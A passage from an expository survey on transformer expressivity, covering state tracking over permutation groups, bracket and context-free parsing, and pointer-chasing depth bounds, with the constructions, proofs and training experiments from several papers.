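They did not run these two tests on S₅, but they did test training that gives the correct order of the cups at only some positions. The transformers got worse as this feedback became sparser, while the LSTM did not.

### How many layers a longer input needs

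The pairing construction of Liu and colleagues needs different weights for every input length, and it omits the step in which each block adds its output to its input. Merrill and Sabharwal removed both restrictions with a looped transformer, which repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ *n* times and then applies nine more layers. One set of weights then recognises a given regular language at every length. If each layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. They report that 32 layers can handle 107 symbols and 80 layers about 440,000, but these figures leave out the rounding. With it, the formula guarantees 64 and about 262,000.

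To see whether training comes close to this, they trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences from A₅. For each depth, they recorded the last position at which the best network was at least 95% accurate. The number of layers needed fits the formula 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8 well (*r*² = 0.93). The table compares it with the two constructions.

| Input length | Looped construction | Construction with separate weights | Fit to trained networks |
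|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 49 layers | 25 layers | 8 layers |
| 64 | 57 | 29 | 13 |
| 128 | 65 | 33 | 18 |
| 256 | 73 | 37 | 23 |

The trained networks need far fewer layers at these lengths, but each doubling of the input adds about five layers instead of four. For 100 steps, the fit gives 16 layers, whereas seven were enough for Liu and colleagues on the same group. Their inputs used only three kinds of shuffle, which probably lets a layer combine more steps at once, and they averaged over positions, which is an easier standard to meet.

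Extra width helped much less. In six-layer networks, each doubling of the width added only about seven symbols to the length they could handle. At that rate, six layers would need a width of roughly 26,000 to reach 64 symbols, which 13 layers reach with a width of 512, though this estimate is based on only four widths. In theory, a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length, or if it writes about log *n* tokens before answering. But applying a block of layers log *n* times is enough to solve the S₅ word problem.

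### Two learned mechanisms

To find out which method transformers learn, Li and colleagues examined the activations of trained models. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model with 12 layers. They trained it further to give the order of either three or five objects after each shuffle in a sequence of 100. They then compared the trained model with four methods a transformer might use.

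They trained probes to read the current order from each layer's activations. For activation patching, they changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for every position up to some point. They measured how many positions they had to restore to recover the original answer.

In the eight-swap example, the answer depends on information about the first swap that is at position 2 after round 1, position 4 after round 2 and position 8 after round 3. If the model uses pairing, the stretch of positions that needs restoring should therefore double with each round. The other methods would produce different patterns.

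| Method | Accuracy of probes, layer by layer | Positions that need restoring |
|---|---|---|
| One shuffle per layer | rises in a straight line | one more with each layer |
| Fixed depth | jumps to 100% at one layer | all of them after that layer |
| Pairing | roughly doubles | roughly double with each layer |
| Parity first, then pairing | roughly doubles for the order, but parity is readable early | double with each layer for the order, but all of them for parity after the early layers |

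Some of the trained models matched the pairing method, and the rest matched the parity-first method. The same model could match either one, depending only on the order of its training data. Li and colleagues found no sign of the other two methods, even for three objects, where a fixed-depth method exists. If models don't learn fixed-depth methods, that may also be why four cups needed about as many layers as five in the earlier experiments.

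A shuffle's parity is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. A model can find the parity of the combined shuffle by counting the odd shuffles so far, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects. In the parity-first models, some early attention heads focused on odd shuffles. With five objects, the two strongest heads gave odd shuffles significantly more attention than even ones at 84% and 81% of the sequence lengths tested, while the highest figure for any head in the pairing models was 6%. When Li and colleagues restored a medium-length stretch of activations in the middle layers of a parity-first model, the model recovered part of the right answer but not its parity.

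Both kinds of model were almost perfectly accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, and then failed abruptly. Li and colleagues compared the lengths at which accuracy fell below 98%. In pairing models, accuracy on the order and on its parity fell below this threshold at the same length. Parity-first models tracked the parity correctly for longer than the order, and were generally less accurate on long sequences. In a separate experiment, five GPT-2 models were all perfectly accurate after training on three objects with sequences of up to 25 shuffles. Without further training, the two pairing models could also handle 50 shuffles, but the three parity-first models could not.

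Pretraining affected which method a model learned, while size made little difference. Pythia models usually learned the pairing method if they were pretrained and the parity-first method if they started from random weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods in both cases. Training a model to predict parity before giving it the full task made it more likely to learn the parity-first method. Li and colleagues note that a pattern matching one method doesn't prove that the model uses exactly that method. They also leave open whether language models do anything similar when they follow a story or a program.

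### Recurrent models and the same limit

An LSTM can track shuffles by updating its state once per symbol, but it has to process the sequence in order, which makes training slow. State-space models and other linear recurrent networks avoid this sequential processing. At each step, they multiply their state by a matrix and add a term that depends on the input. Matrices can be combined in pairs, as shuffles can, so a computer can do much of the work in parallel.

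The best-known models of this type have the same limit as transformers. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that S4 (a model unrelated to the shuffling groups) and Mamba can only solve problems in TC0. S4 multiplies its state by the same matrix whatever the input is. Mamba's matrix depends on the input but is diagonal, so it can rescale each entry of the state but can't move one entry's contents into another.

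The 2024 work also showed how to get past the limit by using matrices that are not diagonal and that change from step to step. A swap of places 2 and 4 can then be represented by a matrix that exchanges entries 2 and 4. *Olmo Hybrid* lists DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and PD-SSM as recent designs that use richer matrices to do this. These models do worse than attention at recalling many details from a long input, because their state has a fixed size, whereas attention can access any earlier position.

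*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the shuffling task as program traces, with variable assignments and occasional print statements that reveal part of the state. In the experiments, linear recurrent networks designed for state tracking did well, while transformers still failed. But the linear networks could do worse than non-linear ones when the operations weren't fully observable. *M²RNN*, from the same year, is a non-linear design whose state is a matrix.

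Transformers with a feedback path can also handle sequences longer than those they were trained on. Tirosh and colleagues trained one on the internal states of a version that had learned the S₅ task one step at a time. The network trained on sequences of at most 16 shuffles, but it was right 96% of the time on sequences of 32 shuffles and 65% of the time on sequences of 64. When they used an ordinary transformer as the teacher instead, the network failed beyond the training lengths.

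Some linear recurrent networks now solve A₅ almost perfectly, and *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) concludes that the task has become less useful for comparing new designs. The number of cups also stays fixed, but a story can introduce new characters and a program can create new variables, so the state a model has to track can grow with the length of the text.

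## Parsing brackets and context-free grammars

Anyone reading a program has to keep track of every bracket that is still open, and any number can be open at once. Each closing bracket must match the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. Theorists call the set of strings that obey this rule a Dyck language. With round and curly brackets, ({()}{}) is in the language, but ({)} isn't, because its two pairs cross.

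English sentences nest in the same way. In "the keys that the man whom the dogs chase carries are old", all three nouns come before the first verb, and each has to be matched with its own verb. Singular and plural act like two types of bracket, because a noun and its verb must agree in number.

### What a parser has to know

We usually check brackets with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. We add each opening bracket to the stack. At each closing bracket, we remove the last entry and check that the types match. The number of entries is the depth. After `({()` the stack holds `({`, so the depth is 2 and the only closing bracket that may come next is `}`.

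Dyck languages are context-free, which means that a context-free grammar can generate them. Each rule of such a grammar replaces one symbol with a string, whatever stands on either side of it. Three rules are enough for our two types of bracket:

- S → (S)S
- S → {S}S
- S → nothing

To parse ({()}{}), we look for the rules that produce it. The first rule gives the outer brackets, (S)S, and the last S becomes nothing. The second rule turns the S inside into {S}S, so we have ({S}S). The first remaining S becomes () and the second becomes {}.

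Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that we can obtain every context-free language from a Dyck language by keeping only the strings that match a regular pattern and then rewriting each symbol. Researchers therefore often use Dyck languages to represent context-free languages in general.

Brackets show where each phrase starts and ends, but most grammars have no such markers. One grammar in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) generates strings of 1s, 2s and 3s. The only phrases that can start with a 1 or a 2 are 11, 12, 121 and 221. Suppose a new phrase begins and we read 12122. If the next symbol is 1, the phrases are 121 and 221. If it is 2, they are 12, 12 and the start of 221. Until we read that sixth symbol, we can't tell whether the first phrase ended after the second symbol or the third.

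A parser can handle this with dynamic programming. It records which types of phrase could have produced each stretch of the string, building the records for longer stretches from those for shorter ones. At each position, it must therefore determine which phrases may have just ended.

### Two types of bracket

Hahn proved that a transformer with hard attention, where each head copies from a single position, can't recognise a Dyck language with two types of bracket, or even with one. As in the proof for PARITY, Hahn fixes some of the input symbols to control where the heads attend, so that the output depends on only a few of the symbols left free. Hahn first makes the opening fifth of the string all opening brackets and the final fifth all closing brackets, so that the symbols fixed to control the heads can't determine whether the string balances.

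For soft attention, he reused the 1/*n* bound on the effect of a single symbol. After `({()}`, the next closing bracket must be round because the first bracket is round. If the first bracket were curly, the next closing bracket would have to be curly too. In a long string, that change barely affects the transformer's output, so it can't reliably predict the bracket's type. Its loss stays a fixed amount above the best possible, under the same assumptions as for PARITY.

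Both results depend on strings of unlimited length, and the first also needs unlimited depth. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, pointed out that people rarely nest clauses more than three deep. They proved that a small transformer can handle strings of any length, with any number of bracket types, if the depth never exceeds some limit *D*. Hahn's argument no longer works in this case, because any string with *D* + 1 opening brackets in a row is invalid.

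A depth limit also makes the language regular, so a finite automaton can recognise it, but the automaton needs a state for every possible stack. With eight types of bracket and a depth of up to 10, there are about 1.2 billion stacks. The transformer doesn't need to hold the whole stack at one position, because the open brackets remain in the earlier columns of the grid.

### A string of depth 3

One construction by Yao and colleagues uses two layers and a causal mask to predict which brackets may come next. The first layer computes the depth. A head averages over the brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. At position 5 of ({()}{}), the sum is 1, so the head outputs 1/5.

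The layer then has to undo the division by 5. The feed-forward block and layer normalisation convert the average into a point on a circle, at an angle of arctan(*d*/(*D* + 2 − *d*)) for depth *d*. With *D* = 3, depths 0 to 3 lie at about 0°, 14°, 34° and 56°, wherever they occur in the string. Layer normalisation gets around Hahn's bound for soft attention, as it does in some of the designs for PARITY.

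The second layer finds the latest opening bracket at the current depth. For *D* = 3, an opening bracket at the current depth scores more than 182 and everything else scores at most 181. A small term that grows with position gives the latest of these brackets the highest score, and the head copies from it.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | { | ( | ) | } | { | } | ) |
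| Average from layer 1 | 1/1 | 2/2 | 3/3 | 2/4 | 1/5 | 2/6 | 1/7 | 0/8 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Position that layer 2 copies from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | start |
| Closing bracket that may come next | ) | } | ) | } | ) | } | ) | none |

Two layers are enough because of precomputation. Layer 1 computes the depth at position 1 without any information from later brackets, and positions 5 and 7 can both look it up in layer 2.

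Their other construction decides whether a complete string is valid. It cancels matching pairs from the inside out, one level per layer. In our string, the first layer cancels two pairs, positions 3 and 4 and positions 6 and 7. The second cancels 2 and 5, the third cancels 1 and 8, and the fourth checks that no brackets remain. This takes *D* + 1 layers and some heads that attend to the right, so it wouldn't work with a causal mask.

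Yao and colleagues trained transformers on the prediction task, using strings of up to 700 symbols with eight bracket types and a depth of up to 10, and measured how often they chose the right closing bracket. Networks with at least two layers were almost perfect at the training lengths. On strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols, they stayed almost perfect only if each position's encoding was a single number proportional to the position. The two standard encodings failed at these lengths because training had not covered the values for those positions.

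They then varied the number of bracket types from 2 to 128 and the depth limit from 3 to 15. Two-layer transformers scored over 99.9% at the training lengths and over 94% on longer strings in every case. An LSTM, which has to fit the whole stack into its state, fell below 80% with many bracket types and a high depth limit.

### Different solutions to the same task

The attention patterns of trained networks may suggest which method they use. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) reported patterns they considered compatible with a stack. Yao and colleagues describe these patterns as second-layer heads that attend almost entirely to the last open bracket, much as in their own construction. The pattern was less regular at greater depths, and accuracy on long strings with two types of bracket was only 58.82%.

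A transformer can also solve the task without such a head. For example, a head could attend equally to all earlier brackets, with each closing bracket cancelling its partner's contribution, so that only the unclosed brackets still contribute. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studies two-layer transformers with a very simple first layer and gives a condition on the attention pattern, called perfect balance, that is necessary and sufficient for the best possible predictions at every length. Training the networks to have more balanced attention improved their results on longer strings. Both stack-like and other attention patterns can solve the task, and the patterns in trained networks typically didn't match the stack-like one exactly. So it's risky to infer a network's method from one head's attention pattern.

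### Parsing any context-free grammar in parallel

Brackets are among the easier context-free languages to recognise. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that a fixed number of layers is enough for any number of bracket types and any nesting depth, if numbers have on the order of log *n* bits. True/false formulas that evaluate to "true" also form a context-free language, but recognising them is as hard as the S₅ word problem, so a fixed number of layers is again not enough unless TC0 equals NC1.

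Jerad and colleagues proved that a transformer can recognise every context-free language if it can repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs and use filler tokens. Filler tokens have no content and are added after the input to give the transformer more positions at which to compute in parallel.

Parsing from the outside is slow when the parse is very lopsided. With eight pairs of brackets, each inside the next, every step removes only one pair, so a string of *N* symbols nested this way takes *N*/2 steps. Cutting the parse in the middle is faster. It gives an inner phrase of four pairs and an outer shell of four pairs with a gap in it. We can check these two parts separately and cut each again, and after three rounds only single pairs are left.

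Such a cut always exists because, as Camille Jordan proved in 1869, every tree has a point whose removal leaves pieces with at most half the original points each. To handle these pieces, the algorithm uses two kinds of claim. An ordinary claim is that a stretch is a phrase of type A. A claim with a gap is that a stretch would be a phrase of type A if a given part of it were a phrase of type B. Since every cut halves the problem, about 2 log₂ *N* steps are enough.

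The right cut isn't known in advance, so the algorithm has to try every possible cut at once. A claim with a gap has four endpoints, two for the stretch and two for the gap, so there are about *N*⁴ claims. Each can be cut in about *N*² ways, so the transformer needs on the order of *N*⁶ filler tokens. Ignoring constant factors, that is 64 million for an input of 20 symbols.

Parsing takes less computation if the grammar is unambiguous, meaning no string has more than one parse. English is ambiguous, since "I saw the man with the telescope" has two parses, but many programming languages are unambiguous. With an unambiguous grammar, the transformer can work upwards from single symbols and needs only ordinary claims. In each round, it links every unconfirmed claim to the smaller claims that would prove it, given what it has already confirmed. A claim is true if a chain of links leads from it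 to a confirmed claim.

In an unambiguous grammar, there is at most one path between two claims. The links from each claim therefore form a tree, which the transformer can check in about log *N* loops. It repeats this check about log *N* times, for a total of about log² *N* loops. There are about *N*² claims with *N* possible links each, so it needs about *N*³ filler tokens, or 8,000 for 20 symbols.

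Linear grammars, whose rules each produce at most one symbol that still needs replacing, require even fewer resources. All these figures assume that some heads can attend to later positions. If every head has a causal mask, the resources required increase by a factor of *N*.

| Type of language | Loops | Filler tokens | Filler tokens with a causal mask throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free language | log *N* | *N*⁶ | *N*⁷ |
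| Unambiguous | log² *N* | *N*³ | *N*⁴ |
| Unambiguous and linear | log *N* | *N*² | *N*³ |

These are upper bounds, and some languages need much less. True/false formulas need only log *N* loops and no filler tokens if each operator comes after the values it combines, as in "1 0 or". Each operator's position can then find its two inputs and compute its own value once theirs are ready.

Jerad and colleagues also trained transformers to decide whether a string belongs to a given language. They compared a fixed number of layers with a number of loops that grows as log *N*, with and without about *N* filler tokens. The figures are the best accuracy from five runs.

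| Language | Fixed depth | Loops | Loops and filler tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| One type of bracket | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Two types of bracket | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| Palindromes | 68% | 67% | 72% |
| True/false formulas, operator in the middle | 80% | 78% | 81% |
| True/false formulas, operator last | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The largest gain, eight points, was on formulas with the operator last, where the theory predicts that loops alone should help. But accuracy on these was still only 75%, far from a solution, and the same formulas in ordinary notation gained only one point. Fixed-depth networks also got many bracket strings wrong, although there are weights that would get them right. The experiments provide little evidence about the general parsing algorithm, since the networks had *N* filler tokens rather than *N*⁶.

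The accuracy on brackets is also lower than in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Their networks predicted the next closing bracket in a valid string, whereas these networks classified whole strings, many of them presumably invalid.

### Phrase structure in trained models

Allen-Zhu and Li studied a standard 12-layer GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters. They designed seven-level grammars in which each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. The hardest grammars have only three symbols at each level below the top, which means many short stretches of a string could belong to several types of phrase. Typical strings have 200 to 350 symbols. They trained the models on 4.9 billion symbols of text without giving them the rules.

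In the test, each model received the first 50 symbols of a new string and had to complete the string validly. Most completions were valid. The models can't have memorised the answers, because the hardest grammar probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings. GPT-2's original position encodings worked less well than relative encodings, which are based on the distance between tokens. On the hardest grammar, the average divergence from the true next-symbol probabilities was 0.00455 with the original encodings and 0.00043 with relative ones, where zero is a perfect match.

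These results are consistent with the theory. A symbol can't reappear at a lower level, so the grammars have no recursion and no string can be longer than 729 symbols. A fixed number of layers can be enough for such a language.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to predict the type of phrase each symbol belonged to at every level. Level 6 has the shortest phrases and level 2 the longest. For the hardest grammar, the accuracies at the last layer were as follows:

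| Model | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original encodings | 100% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-2, relative encodings | 100% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Fixed attention | 100% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Untrained network | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

DeBERTa trains by filling in missing words using the text on both sides. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it learns less about long phrases because it can usually guess a missing symbol from its neighbours.

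*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers that predict missing words in text generated by grammars whose rules have probabilities. The standard method for such grammars, the inside-outside algorithm, computes two probabilities for each stretch of a sentence and each type of phrase. The inside probability is the probability that the phrase produces those words, and the outside probability is the probability of the rest of the sentence around such a phrase. Their product measures how likely the sentence is to contain the phrase at that position. The paper proves that this algorithm gives the best possible predictions of missing words when a grammar generated the text, which is a reason to expect training to favour it.

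The exact construction is far larger than real models. For an English grammar with 1,600 types of phrase and word, and sentences of 25 words, it needs about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and vectors with 80,000 entries. BERT, a widely used model of this type, has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors with 768 entries. Keeping only the most common types and compressing their probabilities reduces the construction to 15 heads per layer and about 1,000 entries. This lowers the parsing score from 75.9 to 68.2 out of 100, compared with under 40 for a baseline that always branches to the right. The smaller version still needs two layers per word, because it builds up phrases one length at a time. Halving the parse at each step, as Jerad and colleagues do, would reduce the depth but require much more width.

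Earlier work found that probes for sentence structure did much worse on grammatical but meaningless sentences, which suggests the probes relied partly on word meanings. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on text generated from a grammar, where meaning gives no clues. Probes of these models still recovered approximate parse trees and information about the probabilities that the inside-outside algorithm computes.

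Jerad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, who found that transformers learn the smaller grammars within a larger one in parallel. They also cite evidence that transformers have more trouble parsing ambiguous grammars, which is consistent with their own constructions, since these require more resources for ambiguous grammars.

### Summaries at the end of a phrase

The probes in the table could combine activations from the whole string. Allen-Zhu and Li next restricted them to a single position, or to that position and its two neighbours. The restricted probes could still identify a phrase's type accurately at its last symbol, which is the first position with access to the whole phrase under a causal mask. The type often can't be known at the start of the phrase.

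Later positions can then use this summary without rereading the phrase. In the earlier example, 121221, the grammar combines 121 and 221 into a larger phrase. Position 6 has to determine that 221 has just ended and that 121 ended right before it. For the second fact, it only needs to read position 3. The summary there has to be provisional, because after three symbols the phrases could still turn out to be 12 and 12. Position 3 can't revise its summary later, so position 6 has to determine which division into phrases is correct.

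The attention patterns fit this account. Heads generally attend more to nearby tokens, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance. After this correction, the last symbol of a phrase attended most strongly to the ends of the nearest earlier phrases. A parser needs to read the same positions to join two neighbouring phrases or to work out which phrase may come next.

However, a model doesn't need heads that attend to phrase ends to represent phrases. In the table's "fixed attention" model, each head averages over a fixed number of preceding tokens, from 1 to 255, whatever the tokens are. Probes read phrase types from this model as accurately as from the model with relative encodings, though it predicted the next symbol less accurately (a divergence of 0.00112 on the hardest grammar). Probes also don't show that the model uses these phrase summaries when it processes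 later tokens.

Probes found short phrases in lower layers and longer phrases only in higher layers. We would expect this if the model builds each phrase from summaries of its parts, since a position can use a summary only in layers above the one that computes it.

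## Following a chain of pointers

A pointer is an entry in a table that names another entry. A parser usually finds the parts of a phrase next to each other, but a pointer can lead anywhere in the prompt. The task is to start at one entry and follow *k* pointers in a row, where each lookup is called a hop. If a prompt says that Turing was born in London and that London is in the UK, finding the country of Turing's birth takes two hops. Mathematicians call this function composition, because it applies one function (the country of a city) to the result of another (the birthplace of a person). The whole table is in the prompt, so the model doesn't need any facts from its training.

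### Eight pointers

In the table below, A points to D, B points to F, and so on. E points to itself, so a chain that reaches E stays there.

| Entry | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to | D | F | H | G | E | C | B | E |
| After 2 hops | G | C | E | B | E | H | F | E |
| After 4 hops | F | E | E | C | E | E | H | E |

Suppose the prompt ends by asking where six hops from A lead. The route is D, G, B, F, C, H, so the answer is H. The obvious method uses one layer per hop. The question's position attends to entry A in layer 1 and copies D, attends to entry D in layer 2 and copies G, and so on until it copies H in layer 6. The table's positions contribute only their original pointers.

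Pointer doubling also uses those positions. In layer 1, every entry attends to the entry it points to and copies that entry's pointer, which gives it a two-hop pointer. For example, A gets G from D. In layer 2, every entry follows its two-hop pointer and copies the two-hop pointer of the entry it reaches, so A gets F from G. Each layer doubles the length of the jumps. The question's position can therefore cover six hops in two jumps, moving two hops from A to G in layer 2 and four hops from G to H in layer 3.

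Three layers are enough for any number of hops *k* up to 7, and ten layers for up to 1,023, because every whole number is a sum of different powers of two. The number of layers therefore grows with log *k*. The method for combining shuffles in pairs uses the same idea, but there each block only has to find the block just before it.

Doubling is a form of precomputation because the entries compute their jumps without information about the question. Most of the jumps go unused. The question about A uses two of the 16 jumps in the last two rows of the table.

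### The order of the table

Doubling works for a table in any order if the model has no causal mask. With a mask, an entry can copy its successor's pointer only if the successor appears earlier in the prompt. Here are the same eight pointers in two orders, with the jumps the model can compute at each entry.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Favourable order** | E→E | H→E | C→H | F→C | B→F | G→B | D→G | A→D |
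| 2 hops (layer 1) | E | E | E | H | C | F | B | G |
| 4 hops (layer 2) | E | E | E | E | E | H | C | F |
| **Unfavourable order** | A→D | D→G | G→B | B→F | F→C | C→H | H→E | E→E |
| 2 hops (layer 1) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | E |
| 4 hops (layer 2) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | E |

In the unfavourable order, A is at position 1 and can't read anything from D at position 2. Only E can compute its jumps, because it points to itself. The question's position can still read the whole table, but it has to make all six hops itself, which takes six layers instead of three.

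A transformer could get around this by storing the jumps in different places. D's position comes after A's, so D's position can detect that A points to D and record that two hops lead from A to G. If only one entry points to each place, the recorded jumps can double in length just as the pointers do. But if a hundred entries point to D, then D's position has to record a hundred jumps, and its vector may not have room for them. So a bad order rules out the simplest form of doubling, but the transformer doesn't always need one layer per hop.

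### Two functions in one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single layer can't reliably make even two hops if the tables are large. Suppose a prompt contains a table of everyone's mother and a table of each mother's profession, each with *n* entries, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has *H* heads, each of which outputs *d* numbers of *p* bits. If *H*(*d* + 1)*p* is less than *n* log₂ *n*, the layer gets some questions wrong.

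The proof treats the layer as a conversation between three people. Faye has the table of professions, Grace has the table of mothers, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. A head's weighted average is one sum over all the tokens divided by another. Each person can compute their own tokens' share of both sums, so Faye has to send only *d* + 1 numbers per head, or *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits in total, for Xavier to compute the layer's answer.

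But Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, so her message has to work for every possible mother. There are *nⁿ* possible tables of professions, and it takes *n* log₂ *n* bits to tell them apart. With fewer bits, two tables lead to the same message. Those tables differ in some entry, and if that entry is for John's mother, Xavier gives the wrong answer for at least one of them.

This bound applies at realistic sizes. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, Faye can send about 66,000 bits, so the theorem covers tables with more than about 5,300 entries. At 10,000 entries, the error rate on random tables is at least 17% under the theorem. According to Peng and colleagues, the argument even covers a single lookup if the prompt ends with "where was Einstein born?" and the answer has to come from the last token. That token doesn't contain the name, so the layer would first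 have to fetch it.

A second layer solves the problem, because the transformer can look up the mother in the first layer and her profession in the second. For deeper networks, the question is how the number of layers required grows with the number of hops.

### Many hops in few layers

In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task in which the pointers are implicit in a string of letters. Each letter points to the letter that followed its previous occurrence. In the string bdacbadb, the final *b* previously occurred at position 5, where it was followed by an *a*. That *a* previously occurred at position 3, where it was followed by a *c*, so two hops from the end lead to *c*. Every pointer leads to the left, so the order is always favourable.

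They proved that a transformer with a causal mask can follow *k* hops with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. It needs only one head per layer, and its vectors don't have to get longer as the string does. Following the first pointer takes two layers. In the first layer, each position fetches the letter before it. In the second, each position searches for the latest position preceded by the right letter. After that, each extra layer doubles the number of hops the transformer can follow. The proof assumes numbers with on the order of log *N* bits for a string of *N* letters, and feed-forward blocks that can compute any function.

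They also showed that the depth has to grow with log *k*, but this depends on a conjecture about distributed computing. The conjecture is that machines that each hold a small part of a graph and exchange messages in rounds need on the order of log *N* rounds to distinguish one ring of *N* points from two rings of *N*/2 points. Sanford and colleagues proved that such machines can simulate each layer of a transformer in a fixed number of rounds. If a transformer could follow *k* hops in too few layers, the machines could therefore simulate it to solve the ring problem in fewer rounds than conjectured. The bound applies when *k* grows as a power of *N*, up to the square root of *N*, and the transformer's width grows more slowly than *k*.

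Trained networks agree well with the theory. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Each network had to handle all values of *k* from 0 to 16. The four-layer network did well up to 4 hops, the five-layer network up to 8 and the six-layer network up to 16. These are the depths the formula gives for those numbers of hops. The attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate pointers in the construction.

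So training found an efficient solution here, though it usually doesn't find the solutions people have designed for PARITY. The mixture of short and long chains probably helped, because a network that has learned two-hop pointers can combine them into four-hop pointers.

Recurrent networks can't use this shortcut, because the letter that starts the chain comes last and they can't go back to the earlier letters. Sanford and colleagues proved that such a network, even one like Mamba, needs at least *k* layers or a state whose size grows in proportion to *N*/*k*⁶. They proved similar limits for some forms of attention that reduce computation by approximating the attention weights or comparing only some pairs of positions.

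### A depth bound without a conjecture

Earlier lower bounds for deep transformers all rely on unproven conjectures, such as TC0 being different from NC1. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound that needs no such conjecture. It applies to decoders, which have a causal mask, rather than encoders, whose positions can attend in both directions.

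In their task, most hops also depend on a separate part of the question. For example, we might have to find Ann's manager in one year, then that person's manager in another year, and so on. The prompt gives the tables first, then the starting person's name, and then the years. The tables start with the one for the final hop.

Each table comes after the one it leads to, which would help if the years came first. But the model doesn't have the years while it processes the tables, so to precompute a two-hop pointer, an entry would have to store a separate result for every possible year. Chen and colleagues allow so many possible values that these results can't fit into the vectors.

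They proved that a decoder with *L* layers can't solve this task with *L* tables if *Hdp* is at most *n*^(1/2⁴ᴸ), for a prompt of *n* tokens. With one more layer, it can. The last position fetches the starting name in the first layer and does one lookup in each remaining layer, using a single head per layer and vectors that grow only as a power of log *n*.

The proof again uses a conversation, now between players who each hold a different part of the prompt. The conversation has *L* rounds, one per layer. In each round, every player questions the players holding earlier parts and receives short replies. Because of the mask, the earlier players then forget the questions.

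Chen and colleagues show that the replies always leave too many possibilities open. After each round, they construct a set of many possible versions of the tables at the start of the prompt, and a set of possible versions of everything after them. For any given version of the later part, all the versions of the earlier tables lead to the same replies.

To extend the argument by a round, Chen and colleagues move one table from the earlier part to the later part. The players after that table have received the same replies for every remaining version of it, so their next questions can't depend on which version it is. The replies from the tables before it can't depend on it either. This limits the number of different sets of replies, so choosing the most common set keeps many possible tables for the next round.

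After *L* rounds, the last player would have received the same replies under many versions of the table for the final hop. At least two of these versions have different correct answers to some question that can still come up. The decoder gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

The theorem has no practical consequences for prompts of realistic length, because its bound on width is so small. With one head, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, *Hdp* is 1,024. For two layers, the theorem then applies only to prompts of at least 1,024²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷⁰. It is still valuable because it proves, without relying on a conjecture, that the limit on depth exists.

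An encoder can solve the same task with far fewer layers. Every position reads the years in the first layer, which turns the tables into ordinary pointers, and the encoder then uses doubling. It needs at most 2 log₂ *L* + 1 layers, which is 9 for 16 tables, while a narrow decoder needs 17 once the prompt is long enough. A decoder could use doubling too if the prompt gave the years first, so the decoder's disadvantage comes from both the mask and the position of the question.

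The proof relies on the mask, and Chen and colleagues explain why a similar result would be hard to prove for encoders. If each position can have its own weights, encoders can simulate a type of constant-depth circuit for which researchers have proved very few lower bounds. Proving a strong enough limit on encoders would therefore also be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

### One written step per hop

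If the model can write down each result, it doesn't need extra layers for extra hops. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives a procedure, in an abstract model of attention, where each written step attends to the entry named in the previous step, so *k* hops take *k* steps. Similarly, one layer with a chain of thought can solve the task of Chen and colleagues in about *L* steps. Together with their lower bound, this proves without assuming any conjecture that a chain of thought makes some tasks much easier for a decoder.

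Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least *k* tokens to follow *k* hops in a prompt of *N* tokens, unless the product of its width, number of heads and precision grows in proportion to *N*/*k*⁶. Adding layers can therefore be much more efficient than writing tokens, since the number of layers needs to grow only with log *k*. But the theorem is informative only for very long prompts or short chains. For ten hops in a prompt of a million tokens, *N*/*k*⁶ is 1, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that the transformer must write ten tokens.

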